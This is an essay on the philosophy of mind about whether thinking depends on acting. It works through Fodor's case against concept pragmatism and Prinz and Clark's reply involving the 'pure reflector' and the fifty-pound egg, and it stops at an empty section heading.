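# Does thought depend on action? Embodied accounts of thinking and the case of the thinker that never acts

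## What does it mean to say that thinking depends on acting?

Philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about how far thinking depends on acting. One long-standing view models the mind on a digital computer. Perception supplies input, thinking is the central processing of that input, and action carries out the resulting motor command. Seuchter (2020), in *Action-Related Representations*, calls this view computationalism and lists the American philosopher Jerry Fodor among its prominent advocates. Theories of embodied cognition, a loose family that has grown popular over the past few decades, reject it. They hold that the body and its activity shape thinking, or are even part of it, so we can't understand thought if we treat perception and movement only as input and output.

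The question took its present form in the journal *Mind & Language* in February 2004. In *Having Concepts*, Fodor attacked a view he called concept pragmatism, on which having a concept consists in knowing or being able to do certain things, such as sorting dogs from other animals or drawing the right inferences about them. He preferred what he called concept Cartesianism, on which having the concept DOG requires only being able to think about dogs as dogs. (Names of concepts go in capitals.) Jesse Prinz and Andy Clark replied that this leaves room for a "pure reflector", a being that thinks but never acts, and that real thoughts get their contents from the actions they support. Georges Rey argued instead, in *Fodor's ingratitude and change of heart?* (2004), that Fodor's own theory of content is defeated by the objections Fodor had raised against sorting.

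Fodor's target was broader than action in the everyday sense. It included drawing inferences, which a person can do in an armchair with eyes shut. Prinz and Clark turned the argument about know-how into one about action.

### The thought that there is milk in the fridge

Ana, sitting at her desk, thinks that there is milk in the fridge. Her thought is about milk and a fridge, though neither is near the desk. Philosophers call this property of being about something *intentionality*, a term that has nothing to do with doing things on purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation*, states that have intentionality can be evaluated for truth and accuracy. Something that isn't about anything, such as a pebble, can't be wrong.

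The *content* of Ana's thought is what it represents, namely that there is milk in the fridge. The content determines the conditions under which the thought is true. Ana's thought is true if the milk is there and false if it isn't. Desires also have contents, which determine the conditions under which they are satisfied. *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of Mary, who walked to the refrigerator because she believed there was orange juice in it and wanted to drink some. Everyday explanations like this one connect thought with action. Fodor and his critics both accept that connection, but they disagree about whether it is more than cause and effect.

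Thoughts have parts that recur in other thoughts. For example, MILK occurs in Ana's thought and also in the thought that the milk has gone off. These recurring parts are *concepts*. Margolis and Laurence (2007), in *The Ontology of Concepts*, distinguish two uses of the word. A concept can be a mental representation in a particular thinker's mind or, in the use that comes from the logician Gottlob Frege, an abstract object that many thinkers can grasp. The first use matters here because abstract objects do not act.

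A thought must also exist in some physical form. Egan, in *How to think about mental content*, distinguishes the *vehicle*, a physical state or structure with causal powers, from the content it carries. The word "milk" on a shopping list can be pencil marks or pixels, which are different vehicles with the same content. One vehicle can also carry different contents. Margolis and Laurence cite Rey's example of the same image of Paris serving for thoughts of Paris and for thoughts of France. So we can't always tell what a thought is about by examining its vehicle. Something else has to determine that, and one candidate is what the thinker is ready to do.

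Readiness of this kind is a *disposition*, a tendency to respond in a certain way in certain circumstances, even if those circumstances never arise. A wine glass is fragile even if it never leaves its padded box. Ana has several dispositions involving the milk. She would go to the fridge if she wanted white coffee, she would walk past the dairy shelf in the shop, and she would be surprised to find no milk in the fridge door.

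Some beliefs seem to be purely dispositions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, most people believe that there are no elephants on Jupiter, though they have probably never considered the question. But Fodor takes thinking about a dog to be an episode, something that happens at a particular time, and he takes mental dispositions to be dispositions to have such episodes. His example is Proust's character Swann, whose obsession with Odette consisted largely in being unable to stop thinking about her. Fodor writes that obsession is related to thinking about something much as fragility is related to breaking.

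The two sides of the 2004 exchange disagree about whether Ana's readiness to walk to the fridge follows from her thought about the milk or is part of what makes it a thought about the milk.

### Four claims about dependence

"Thinking depends on acting" can mean at least four things:

- (a) Brains evolved to guide action.
- (b) A child must act in order to learn to think.
- (c) The actions that a thought can support are part of what gives it its content.
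- (d) Nothing that cannot act can think at all.

The word "depends" changes meaning down the list, although the claims sound like weaker and stronger versions of one idea. A fridge depends *causally* on the factory that built it, but an identical machine that came together in some other way would still be a fridge. It depends *constitutively* on having some means of cooling what is inside. A cabinet that never had one is just a cupboard, because a means of cooling is part of what it is to be a fridge.

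Weber and Vosgerau (2012), in *Grounding action representations*, make the same distinction. When a theorist says that motor skills "ground" some form of thinking, this may mean that people need the skills to acquire it, or that the skills are part of what it consists in. Claims (a) and (b) are about causes, while (c) is about constitution. Weber and Vosgerau think the evidence favours the view that some motor abilities are constitutive of some cognitive abilities. This is much more cautious than (c) taken as a claim about thoughts in general, and it concerns abilities, whereas (c) concerns contents.

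Claim (a) is probably the least contentious of the four. Seuchter finds it plausible that the main purpose of sensory systems is to let animals interact successfully with their surroundings, and remarks that a creature that couldn't move itself would hardly need elaborate senses. In *Grounding Procedural and Declarative Knowledge in Sensorimotor Anticipation*, Pezzulo argues that mechanisms for anticipating and simulating events arose to control action, and that evolution only later put them to increasingly sophisticated cognitive uses. If so, (a) explains where these mechanisms came from but not what they now need in order to work. Pezzulo also holds that they determined the first form of representational content, which is already a step towards (c). In *Challenges and Opportunities for Grounding Cognition*, Lawrence Barsalou similarly holds that cognition is not an end in itself and typically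 guides effective action, which still allows for some thoughts that guide no action.

One argument for (b) comes from child development. Pezzulo, Vosgerau and colleagues (2016) argue in *Acting Up* that children must engage actively with the people and things around them to discover increasingly complex regularities in their own bodies and in the world. When a child moves, what it sees and feels changes in regular ways that it can learn to predict. The same chapter also allows for influences other than the child's own actions. Newborns track a face-like triangle of dark blobs for longer than the same triangle upside down, a bias that seems to be present from birth. Monkeys readily learn to fear snakes from a video of another monkey's fright, without going near a snake themselves. So (b) is best read as a claim about how thinking gets started in general, and it would be a stretch to apply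 it to everything a child comes to know.

Suppose that (a) and (b) are both true of Ana. Her ancestors left descendants partly because their brains steered them towards food. As a small child she opened cupboards, knocked over cups and learned that things stay where they are when a door closes on them, and without that she would never have come to think about milk in fridges. Suppose also that a causal link from the world to her head makes her concept MILK a concept of milk, in that milk, rather than water or paint, reliably triggers it. Then the content of her thought doesn't depend on what she can do with it, and (c) is false. If she loses every power to act but still thinks, correctly, that there is milk in the fridge, (d) is false too.

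This story is consistent. It does not refute (c) or (d), because it assumes a rival account of content that a defender of (c) will say is wrong. But it shows that evidence about evolution or infancy cannot prove (c) or (d) without some theory of what content is. It is also true that (c) does not imply (b), because a creature that came into existence fully formed, with all of Ana's dispositions but no childhood, would be a counterexample to (b) but not to (c).

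| Claim | Applied to Ana's thought | Kind of dependence |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Brains evolved to guide action | She can think about milk because her ancestors' brains steered them towards food | Causal, over the history of the species |
| (b) A child must act in order to learn to think | Without reaching, pouring and spilling she would never have come to think about milk | Causal, over one life |
| (c) The actions a thought can support help to give it its content | Her thought is about milk in the fridge partly because it readies her to go there for milk | Constitutive |
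| (d) Nothing that cannot act can think | If she could do nothing, she would have no thoughts about milk or anything else | A condition on being a thinker at all |

Claims (c) and (d) do not entail each other either. Perhaps (c) holds for thoughts about food and tools but not for thoughts about prime numbers, so a being that could not act might still do arithmetic. Claim (d) follows from (c) only if (c) covers every thought, the actions in question are ones the thinker itself could perform, and no content survives without them. Someone might also accept (d) and reject (c) because they think only active living things have minds, whatever gives their thoughts content. As stated, (d) is very strong, since it implies that a person who became completely unable to act this morning stopped thinking this morning. A more careful version would say that nothing can think if it has *never* been able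 to act.

The claims often appear together in the literature. Pezzulo and colleagues write about how children develop, but they also report with approval the broader view that a living organism can "know" its environment at all only through action. *Socializing Sensorimotor Contingencies*, a paper on the recent turn towards action in cognitive science, describes sensing, perceiving and understanding as inseparable from doing. That could be (c), (d), or a vivid way of putting (b). One has to check each argument to see which claim it could support.

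### What counts as acting

The claim is unclear partly because "action" can mean several things. Seuchter, who is sympathetic to the action-based approach, complains that most such accounts agree that action is important but analyze it only superficially. A theorist who says that thought depends on action may mean movements that the thinker has made, could make, or imagines, or activity in the brain areas that control movement. Actions also differ in complexity. In Seuchter's terms, reaching for a glass is a simple action, while giving a toast at a reception is a complex one that includes it.

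In the four claims, an action is an overt movement or some other effect that a thinker has on its surroundings. Ana acts when she opens the fridge, gets someone else to open it, or operates a switch through a device that needs no movement from her. Seuchter notes that theorists generally take action to be goal-directed behaviour, which excludes sneezes and the heat Ana's body gives off. Picturing the walk to the kitchen, however vividly, does not count as an action either.

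Some philosophers would object that thinking is itself something we do. When Ana sets about working out whether the milk will last until Friday, it takes effort, it can go well or badly, and she can break it off, so it looks like a private act. Fodor's wording leaves the matter open, since he describes episodes of thinking as things we are disposed "to do or suffer", and Swann surely suffers his thoughts rather than doing them. The definition leaves out mental acts because counting thinking as acting would make (d) true by definition, and we would learn nothing from it about fridges, bodies or brains.

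The word "active" needs similar caution. Pezzulo and colleagues use it for bodily movement and also for exploration more broadly, as in active learning. A child who lies still and shifts her attention from one sound to another may well be exploring, but she is not acting in the sense defined above, as she would be if she turned her head to follow a face.

### The inactive thinker as an idealisation

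An idealisation is a deliberate misdescription that helps to explain or predict something. The standard example is the frictionless plane. Physics students work out how fast a block slides down a slope that has no friction, knowing that no such slope exists. Ignoring friction makes the effects of the other influences easier to see. It is harmless if friction makes little difference to the result or can be added back later.

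Theories of thought idealise too, and Margolis and Laurence give an example that has nothing to do with action. With ten choices for each word, an English speaker can understand at least 10<sup>20</sup> sentences of twenty words, roughly a thousand times the number of seconds in the history of the universe. If we ignore the limits of memory and attention, which every actual person has, there is no upper bound on the thoughts a person can think. Margolis and Laurence see no reason why idealisation should be more suspect in the study of the mind than elsewhere, and Fodor, in a footnote, calls such limits on performance a red herring and proposes to ignore them. Theorists who tie thought to action idealise as well. Barsalou presents his cycle of perception, cognition and action as an idealised series of separate phases, and says that in real life the phases may overlap or drop out.

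A thinker that never acts might be another case of this kind. Fodor can accept that every thinker anyone has met does things. His account of having a concept mentions only the ability to think about something, so it would apply unchanged to a mind that never acts. If action is to thought as friction is to the sliding block, leaving it out is a convenient and harmless simplification. But if (c) is true, leaving out action is more like leaving out the slope, because the theorist would have removed part of what made the inner state a thought about milk.

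## Why did Fodor hold that thinking comes before acting?

Fodor thought that what a person can think about explains what the person knows and can do. On his view, Ana can tell milk from cream, and can infer from an empty carton that her coffee will be black, because she can already think about milk. He thought most twentieth-century philosophers had the order backwards, since they tried to explain what a person can think about by what the person knows or can do. He made the case in *Having Concepts* and again in *LOT 2: The Language of Thought Revisited* (2008), the sequel to a 1975 book that argued we think in an inner system of symbols that resembles a language.

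As Fodor stated Concept Cartesianism, having the concept DOG requires only being able to think about dogs "as such". Suppose that dogs are Granny's favourite animals. Someone who wonders what Granny's favourite animals eat is in a sense wondering about dogs, but may not know that the animals are dogs. That person shows that they have DOG only by thinking of the animals *as* dogs.

Fodor also had a wider motive. He took thinking about a dog to be an episode, so he could say that a thought causes behaviour much as one billiard ball moves another. He wrote that if thoughts were dispositions, they would cause behaviour only in the way that fragility causes a glass to break. He also wanted facts about minds to be as independent of onlookers as facts about mountains. If having a concept means getting certain things right, there must at least in principle be someone who could judge whether the thinker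 gets them right, and the American philosopher Donald Davidson accepted that a thinker needs others. Fodor found this very hard to believe. He remarked that a glacier is all it takes to make a sinkhole, so it would be odd if a thought needed an interpreter.

### What a concept pragmatist claims

Fodor reduced concept pragmatism to a minimal version, built on the capacities to infer and to sort, so that he had a definite view to criticise. If an old woman swallowed a tree, it follows that she swallowed something vegetable, which does not follow if she swallowed a fly. The difference comes from the concept TREE, so perhaps having that concept requires being ready to accept some inferences like this one. Perhaps having the concept RED requires being able to sort red things from things of other colours, in which case some colour-blind people lack it. Pragmatists don't require sorting for every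 concept, since there is nothing to sort with a concept like AND.

Fodor believed that philosophers who disagreed about nearly everything else, including B. F. Skinner, W. V. Quine, Gilbert Ryle and Ludwig Wittgenstein, shared the minimal view that having a concept is a kind of know-how. Of these four, only Skinner and Quine wanted to describe that know-how in purely behavioural terms. Fodor's three arguments against the view concern analyticity, compositionality and circularity. He did not claim that they were proofs, and said he would settle for arguments that were "merely overwhelmingly persuasive".

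### Analyticity

Suppose that having a concept does require accepting inferences it appears in. A pragmatist can then say that it requires accepting all of them (holism) or only some (molecularism).

Holism has the awkward result that hardly any two people share a concept. Suppose Ana believes that milk soothes burns and her brother doesn't. If every inference a person makes about milk helps determine their concept of it, the two have different concepts of milk, and when she says the milk has gone off and he says it hasn't, they are not disagreeing. Fodor added that nobody could remember what they used to believe, because any change of belief would change the concepts involved. Some holists reply that similar concepts are good enough for agreement and memory. Fodor rejected this reply, citing his earlier work with Ernie Lepore.

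Molecularism avoids these results but needs a principle for choosing which inferences a concept requires. The traditional principle relies on the distinction between *analytic* truths, which hold purely because of what their words or concepts mean, and *synthetic* truths, which are all the rest. "Bachelors are unmarried" is the standard example of an analytic truth. On this view, having BACHELOR would require accepting that bachelors are unmarried, but not that they own too few saucepans.

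Quine had attacked the distinction by asking how anyone could tell which truths were analytic. Fodor agreed that nobody could, but he disliked the form of the argument, because there can be facts we have no way of finding out. He objected instead that nobody could explain what would make a truth analytic. One suggestion is that the concept BACHELOR contains UNMARRIED, as BROWN COW contains BROWN, but he knew of no independent evidence for such hidden parts. Another is that analytic truths are true by convention, but nobody stipulated what the concept BACHELOR applies to, and even "copper is a metal" is true partly because of what copper is like.

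This argument relies on the failure of every theory of analyticity so far, so a better theory would weaken it. It also assumes that only an analytic/synthetic distinction could identify the right inferences, and some pragmatists deny that.

### Compositionality

People can think indefinitely many thoughts, and being able to think one thought brings the ability to think related ones. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary, for example, can also think that Mary loves John. The usual explanation, which Fodor regarded as non-negotiable, is that thought is *compositional*, meaning that the content of a complex thought depends only on the contents of its parts and how they fit together.

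He then pointed out that any sensible sorting requirement needs qualifications. Some dogs live too far away for their light ever to reach us, and others died long ago and left no trace. If having DOG required telling every dog from everything else, Fodor wrote, only God would have the concept. A pragmatist can ask at most that someone recognise good examples under favourable conditions. But these qualifications don't combine the way contents do.

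Fodor argued that having a concept can't consist in having a skill for sorting things, and he invented a species, the night-flying bluebird, to show why. Blue things are easiest to recognise in broad daylight, and night-fliers are easiest to recognise at night. Perhaps the best way to recognise a night-flying bluebird is by a song that only this species sings after dark, which nobody could work out from knowing how to spot blue things and night-fliers. Someone could therefore have both sorting skills and lack the skill for the combination. Yet anyone who can think BLUEBIRD and NIGHT-FLYING can think NIGHT-FLYING BLUEBIRD straight away.

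A pragmatist could weaken the claim and require sorting only for simple concepts. Having BROWN COW would then require no skill with brown cows, only the concepts BROWN and COW and the ability to combine them. This seems to me to avoid the bluebird problem, but "having a concept" would now mean one thing for simple concepts and another for complex ones, and the pragmatist would have to explain why.

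Others doubt that contents combine as neatly as Fodor supposed. Wilson's *LOT 2*, a review of Fodor's book of the same title, describes a child who can draw a brown rainbow approaching a little girl end-on. The child has combined the words correctly but has a mistaken idea of what a rainbow is. Things look brown only in contrast with their surroundings, and real rainbows seldom provide the right contrast. Wilson argues that an adult who understands this has learned further practical skills, which the rule for combining BROWN with RAINBOW leaves out. Fodor could reply that the thought of a brown rainbow applies to whatever is both brown and a rainbow, which may be nothing, and that how we find out is a separate question. He often accused pragmatists of confusing what a thought means with how people know whether it is true.

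### Circularity

Suppose that dogs bark and nothing else does. Someone could then sort dogs from other animals without having the concept DOG, by picking out whatever barks. A silent dog or a barking seal might expose this person, but that kind of test doesn't work for every concept. A triangle is a figure with three angles, and a closed trilateral is a closed figure with three straight sides. Every possible triangle is a closed trilateral and vice versa, so someone who sorts by angles and someone who sorts by sides would sort every figure, real or imaginary, the same way. Yet Fodor thought it clear that a person could have one concept without the other. TWO and THE ONLY EVEN PRIME are another such pair.

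The only sorting that guarantees possession of TRIANGLE is therefore sorting things *as triangles*, which requires already having TRIANGLE. Fodor called this a very small circle. He extended the argument in *LOT 2*. As the philosopher Tim Crane explains in his review *LOT2*, Fodor held that an ability can be as finely differentiated as a thought only if it derives from a thought. People sort triangles as triangles because they intend to, and that intention already contains the concept.

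Inference looked like safer ground for pragmatists, particularly in logic. Christopher Peacocke, in *A Study of Concepts* (1992), had proposed that conjunction, the concept we express with "and", is the concept C that a thinker has by finding three kinds of inference "primitively compelling":

- from *p* C *q*, infer *p*
- from *p* C *q*, infer *q*
- from *p* together with *q*, infer *p* C *q*

Peacocke added that the thinker must find these inferences compelling *because* they have these forms. Fodor observed that without this clause, someone could meet the condition through a reflex, or through a rare disease that made them accept a conjunction exactly when they accepted both halves.

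The form of an inference could mean its logical form, which is what remains when we replace everything except the logical words with letters. "And" is a logical word, so a thinker who responds to logical form already treats the premise as a conjunction and must have AND. Form could instead mean syntactic form, the arrangement of symbols. But the inference is valid because of what "and" means, and no arrangement of symbols can make it valid by itself. Someone could find the arrangement elegant without understanding it. To show that they have AND, a person has to accept the inference as truth-preserving, and to do that they must already understand its premise.

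Fodor held that to have the concept AND is to be able to think conjunctive thoughts, which are true when both of their parts are. He did not dispute that Peacocke's rules could define the word "and", but he denied that a definition of conjunction also explains what it is to have the concept.

This part of the argument is less secure than it looks. Fodor also believed that thinking is computation, and Wilson quotes him as holding that computational processes are by definition syntactic. On that theory, a mind moves from "milk and sugar" to "milk" because of the shape of its symbols. A defender of Peacocke could ask why a step driven by shape is a mere reflex in Peacocke's theory but reasoning in Fodor's. Fodor would presumably answer that in real reasoning the symbols already have their meanings from elsewhere. He had a theory of where DOG gets its meaning, but much less to say about AND,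 because conjunctions, unlike dogs, are not things in the environment that a symbol can respond to.

### Do the arguments apply to bodily action?

Neither sorting nor inferring requires movement. A person can sort dogs from other things by silently judging that this is a dog and that isn't. Minimal concept pragmatism could therefore be true of a being that never moved, so refuting it does not refute the claim that thoughts get part of their content from the actions they can support. To test that claim, we have to repeat the arguments with actions in place of inferences.

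The analyticity argument applies fairly well to actions too. Ana pours milk into her coffee, while her allergic neighbour pours it down the sink. If everything they are ready to do with milk counts towards their concept of it, they don't share that concept. If only some of it counts, we need a principle for deciding which. We need one even though the analytic/synthetic distinction doesn't apply directly to pouring, which is neither true nor false.

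Compositionality causes trouble as well. People stroke pets and grill fish. Anyone who tried to derive the treatment of a pet fish from those two habits would make a serious mistake, yet the thought of a pet fish comes easily to anyone who has PET and FISH. (Psychologists know a version of this as the pet fish problem, because a typical pet fish is neither a typical pet nor a typical fish.)

The most serious difficulty may be circularity. A person reaching for a triangular block makes exactly the same movement as a person reaching for a three-sided one. To say which thought the movement expresses, we have to know what the person was trying to pick up, so we have to use the thought to describe the action.

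Still, a circular analysis can contain a true statement. Perhaps nobody can have the concept TRIANGLE without being able to treat some things as triangles, and nobody can treat things as triangles without having the concept. Each would then require the other, but neither would explain the other. Fodor's argument shows that action can't come before thought, but not that thought can exist without action. Prinz and Clark replied to him partly on this ground.

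### Thought about the world and thought about changing it

Fodor did address action directly in *LOT 2*. In a review also titled *Lot 2* (2009), Rives lists the doctrines that Fodor grouped as pragmatism, including the claim that the mind's distinctive function is to guide action. Rives adds that by the second chapter Fodor's main target is again the view that a concept's inferences make it the concept it is.

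Fodor answered the claim that thought depends on action with a sentence that both Wilson and Crane quote: "Thought about the world is prior to thought about how to change the world." He inferred that knowing *that* something is so comes before knowing *how* to do something, and that Descartes was right and Ryle wrong. Read literally, the sentence compares two kinds of thought and doesn't mention bodily movement. But if working out what to do depends on thinking about how things are, then any action that someone has worked out depends on it too.

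Ana's coffee shows why this is plausible. Suppose she decides to make it white. Her plan depends on at least the following:

1. The coffee is black, and there is milk in the fridge.
2. If she went to the fridge, took out the milk and poured some, the coffee would be white.
3. She wants it white.

Item 1 represents how things are and item 2 how they would be. If she loses either one, she has a wish for white coffee but no plan. But she could keep both and still have no plan, if she prefers her coffee black. So planning requires representing the world, but the reverse doesn't seem to hold.

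Rupert's *LOT 2*, also a review, reports a more general version of the argument. Our best explanation of how people carry out their behaviour presupposes that their mental states have contents, so those contents can't consist in patterns of behaviour. If Ana's belief that there is milk in the fridge just *were* her readiness to go there, citing the belief wouldn't help explain why she went.

An opponent could still resist both versions. The coffee example shows that Ana can have this belief without this plan, and the same goes for any other belief and plan. It doesn't follow that she could have beliefs while being unable to plan anything at all, just as a football match can go on without any one player but not without all of them. Rupert's version is strongest against someone who equates a belief with a single disposition to act. If the belief consists partly in Ana's whole pattern of dispositions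 involving the milk, then citing it does tell us something about this particular walk, namely that it is part of that pattern.

Wilson raises a different objection, based on how people learn mathematics. Students who need the concept of a differentiable manifold (roughly, a space that looks flat and smooth up close, as the Earth does to someone standing on it) can look up the definition in a textbook, but many good students would rather have an expert sketch it for them on a napkin. They pick up a collection of geometrical tricks, reach the right conclusions quickly, and use the definition afterwards as a check. Wilson says that some very good mathematicians never learn the proper definitions of their main concepts. For such people, he argues, it isn't plausible that knowing-that came before knowing-how.

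Wilson suspects that brains generally reuse old routines for new tasks, as programmers do. A programmer can take a routine written to predict a cannonball's flight and use it to calculate how a rope sags, and its symbols then no longer stand for features of cannonballs. Similarly, he suggests that our ancestors' routines for finding their way around may now help us do abstract mathematics.

All of this could be true without threatening Fodor's main claim, because Wilson is describing how people *acquire* concepts, and Fodor's claim is about what it is to have one. The napkin may be a cause of the student's concept without being part of it. The skills Wilson describes are also mostly skills of reasoning, which a student could exercise without moving. His cannonball routine is more of a threat, since it suggests that what a symbol stands for can depend on how it is being used at the time, whereas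 Fodor assumed that the symbols of thought keep their meanings wherever they occur.

### What makes COW mean cow

Fodor held that a concept gets its content from what causes it, rather than from sorting, inferring or acting. In the simplest version of the theory, the inner symbol COW is about cows because cows cause it to occur in the thinker's mind. The connection has to be lawful, so one chance encounter with a cow would not be enough. The property of being a cow must reliably cause COW, as heat reliably makes mercury expand.

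The simplest version can't be right, because it makes mistakes impossible. On a dark night, a horse in a field may also set off COW. If the symbol is about whatever sets it off, it means "cow *or* horse on a dark night", and a person who thinks "cow" when looking at the horse is correct. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

Fodor's solution, worked out in the late 1980s, was to imagine breaking each of the two causal connections in turn to see how they depend on each other.

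- Break the connection between cows and COW, so that cows no longer set off the symbol. Horses on dark nights would stop setting it off as well, because they did so only by being mistaken for cows.
- Break the connection between horses and COW, for example by giving the thinker a torch. Cows would still set off the symbol.

So the horse connection depends on the cow connection, and not the other way round. Fodor called this *asymmetric dependence*. A symbol is about the things that can set it off whether or not anything else can. The horse counts as a mistake because its connection to the symbol depends on the cow's. The same test applies when Ana, at her desk, thinks of milk and then of cows. The thought of milk can set off COW only because COW is already connected with cows, so COW doesn't mean milk.

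The dependence may not run only one way. Suppose all cows came to look like large cushions overnight. Cows would no longer set off COW, but a horse in the dark still might, because it would look the way cows used to look. Fodor has to say that this is the wrong way to break the connection between cows and COW, and that we should imagine the symbol losing its tie to cows altogether. But it is hard to say what that involves without supposing that COW has stopped meaning cow, and meaning is what the theory was supposed to explain.

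Fodor also had to explain which of a symbol's causes the symbol is about. When someone sees a snake, the snake, the light that reaches the eye and the cells at the back of the eye all help to trigger the symbol SNAKE. Fodor's answer in *LOT 2*, as Rupert describes it, is to imagine a duplicate of the viewer standing about three feet to one side, in whom the snake also triggers SNAKE. The duplicate's eyes and cells are at best of the same type as the viewer's, but the same snake is on both causal chains, so the symbol is about the snake.

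Fodor's condition covers only how the animal causes the symbol, not what the thinker does next. A farmer may milk the cow and a nervous walker may climb over the gate, but COW is about cows in both of them for the same reason. Someone who could see the field but do nothing about it would also meet the condition. Walking round an animal for a better look may help to maintain the connection, but then the action is a cause of the connection, not part of the symbol's content. Rival theories such as success semantics and teleosemantics differ from Fodor's because they bring in what the symbol leads to or what it is for.

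Fodor's theory is in tension with his own circularity argument. If every triangle is a closed trilateral, whatever reliably connects a symbol with triangles also connects it with closed trilaterals, so causation can't distinguish the two concepts any better than sorting could. Crane notices that Fodor treats thoughts about George Orwell and thoughts about Eric Blair as different when he attacks pragmatism, but that his own theory gives them the same content because Orwell was Blair.

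Fodor explained how concepts with the same reference can differ by pointing to differences in their symbols. THE EVENING STAR and HESPERUS both refer to the planet Venus, but only the first has EVENING and STAR as parts. HESPERUS and VENUS are both simple, and they differ only as two differently shaped words do. A pragmatist could also appeal to symbols, and say that two people who sort the same figures can have different concepts, TRIANGLE and TRILATERAL, because they use different inner symbols to sort them. Fodor's circularity argument would then be much weaker against sorting accounts of concepts, which fits Rey's complaint that Fodor's objections to sorting also defeat his own theory. The arguments from analyticity and compositionality would be unaffected.

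### Is an ability to think just another kind of know-how?

Colin McGinn accepts much of Fodor's criticism of pragmatism but accuses him of being a pragmatist himself. Fodor equated having a concept with being able to think about something, and pragmatists had been talking about abilities all along. In *Fodor on Concept Possession*, McGinn argues that the equation fails in both directions. Someone with a splitting headache, or with damage to the part of the brain that does the thinking, may have a concept but be unable to think with it, just as a paralysed person has legs but can't walk. And if you could buy a procedure that installed a new concept in under a second, you would in one sense already be able to think about the thing, since you could bring it about that you do, but you wouldn't yet have the concept.

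A commenter on McGinn's essay suggested that Fodor would have treated such cases as exceptions to a rule that holds other things being equal. McGinn replied that Fodor was saying what having a concept *is*, and that a statement of identity, such as "Hesperus is Phosphorus", can't have exceptions of that kind.

I think a better reply is that people often keep abilities they can't use at the moment. A pianist locked out of the house still has the ability to play the piano. This answers the headache case, and also the procedure case, since being able to buy piano lessons is not the same as being able to play. The case of permanent brain damage is harder to answer. McGinn thinks that a concept is a mental representation that can combine with others, and that it normally gives its owner the ability to think about something but is not the same as that ability.

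Fodor could accept that correction with little change to his view. He already believed in mental representations, and his causal theory was meant to explain what they are about. Replacing "able to think about dogs" with "has a symbol that is about dogs" would take the theory further from know-how without changing the role of action. McGinn also describes thinking as an intentional action, but it is not an action in the sense that matters here, since it need not affect the thinker's surroundings.

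Other philosophers have tried to save concept pragmatism by weakening it. Rives has defended a version called judgment pragmatism, on which having a concept depends on being disposed to make certain judgments with it. These judgments need not amount to knowledge. For example, someone who has the concept COW might have to be disposed to judge that something is an animal when they take it to be a cow. This version largely drops the idea that having a concept means getting things right, which Fodor strongly disliked, and leaves a claim about how people's minds work.

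Fodor's question about which judgments matter applies here too. A judgment pragmatist could answer that they are the ones psychologists need to explain what people with the concept have in common. This answer doesn't require COW to have ANIMAL as a hidden part, because two simple concepts can be linked by a disposition to move from one to the other. It is an open question whether psychology will pick out a stable set of such judgments, and the answer may differ between concepts.

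Even if judgment pragmatism is right, it does not make having a concept depend on acting. A being that made every required judgment about cows but never moved or affected anything would have the concept COW on both Rives's view and Fodor's.

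## How did Prinz and Clark argue that thoughts get their content from what they help us do?

In *Putting Concepts to Work*, Prinz and Clark (2004) objected that Fodor's account of concepts cuts every constitutive link between thinking and doing. They knew Fodor could say that Ana's thought about milk causes her to go to the fridge, but on his account she could have had exactly the same thought even if it had no connection with anything she could do.

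Prinz and Clark identify two kinds of being that Fodor's account allows. One is the pure reflector, which thinks and never acts. The other is an agent that acts a great deal, but whose concepts don't affect its actions. For example, a man with a busy life could have the concept EGG by Fodor's standard, though his thoughts about eggs never affect how he treats them. He correctly thinks there is an egg on the chair, wants to keep it whole and knows that sitting on it would break it, but he sits on it. He isn't being absent-minded, because he is like this with eggs every day. Fodor would have to accept that this man has EGG, even if he said that something was badly wrong with him.

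A good theory of thought can allow for strange beings, just as a good definition of a chair allows for a chair that nobody ever sits on. Fodor didn't claim that pure reflectors exist, so his critics had to show either that they are impossible or that, by allowing for them, he had overlooked what gives thoughts their content in the creatures that do exist. Prinz and Clark mostly argued the second, saying that naturally evolved creatures are not pure reflectors.

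### Supercharged pragmatism

Fodor's minimal pragmatist required only sorting and inferring, which a motionless being could do. Prinz and Clark went further with what they called supercharged pragmatism, the view that concepts are complexes of action-oriented abilities. The concept EGG might include the abilities to pick up an egg without crushing it, crack it on the rim of a bowl, look for one in the fridge door or under a hen, and keep it away from a guest with an allergy. It would also include the abilities to recognise eggs and draw conclusions about them.

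Because the concept is a complex of abilities, it needn't depend on any one of them. Someone who has never cooked can still buy eggs and carry them home, and someone with both arms in plaster can still ask for an omelette. Similarly, a person who can't reverse into a tight space can still drive. This flexibility makes the view more plausible than a theory that ties each concept to a single response, but it also makes it harder to say how many of the abilities a person could lose before losing the concept.

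Supercharged pragmatism doesn't have to put doing before thinking, so Prinz and Clark can accept Fodor's circularity argument. They only have to deny that the thought could exist without any of the abilities. But if they accept the argument, they can't offer the abilities as a complete explanation of content in other terms.

### The fifty-pound egg

Fodor had also argued, using his example of a night-flying bluebird, that skills don't combine in the way contents do. Prinz and Clark's example was a fifty-pound egg. Nobody has ever handled one (an ostrich egg weighs about three pounds), but anyone can think about one. Most people will immediately expect that it would take two people to carry, that a teaspoon wouldn't break its shell, and that something enormous laid it. Neither ordinary eggs nor ordinary fifty-pound objects, such as sacks of cement, have these features. Such features are called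 *emergent* because they appear only in the combination.

Both sides can use this example. Fodor could say that this is another case where people's knowledge of a combination doesn't come from their knowledge of its parts, so such knowledge can't be part of the concept. Prinz and Clark concluded that real concepts don't combine as neatly as Fodor required, so it is unfair to demand this of a pragmatist's concepts.

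Prinz and Clark still had to explain why people who can think about eggs and about fifty-pound things can also think about fifty-pound eggs. They answered that composition is an ability people use when they need it. Ana has seen many goldfish, so she can think about pet fish by remembering some, without working anything out from PET and FISH. She has no memories of fifty-pound eggs, so she has to combine concepts she already has. She might start with an egg, make it much heavier, and use what she knows about heavy, fragile things to fill in the rest. A birdwatcher can likewise combine BLUEBIRD and NIGHT-FLYING, and find out about the song later.

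This seems a good answer to the bluebird example. Fodor asked for an explanation of why people who can think the parts can think the whole, and a general ability to combine concepts provides one. But it leaves open what the combined concept includes. Suppose Ana expects the fifty-pound egg to have a shell as thick as a brick, and her brother expects it to collapse under its own weight. If these expectations are part of their concepts, they have combined the same parts in the same way and ended up with different concepts. If they aren't, Prinz and Clark need a way to tell which abilities are part of a concept, which is the difficulty Fodor raised in his analyticity argument.

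### Similar concepts instead of identical ones

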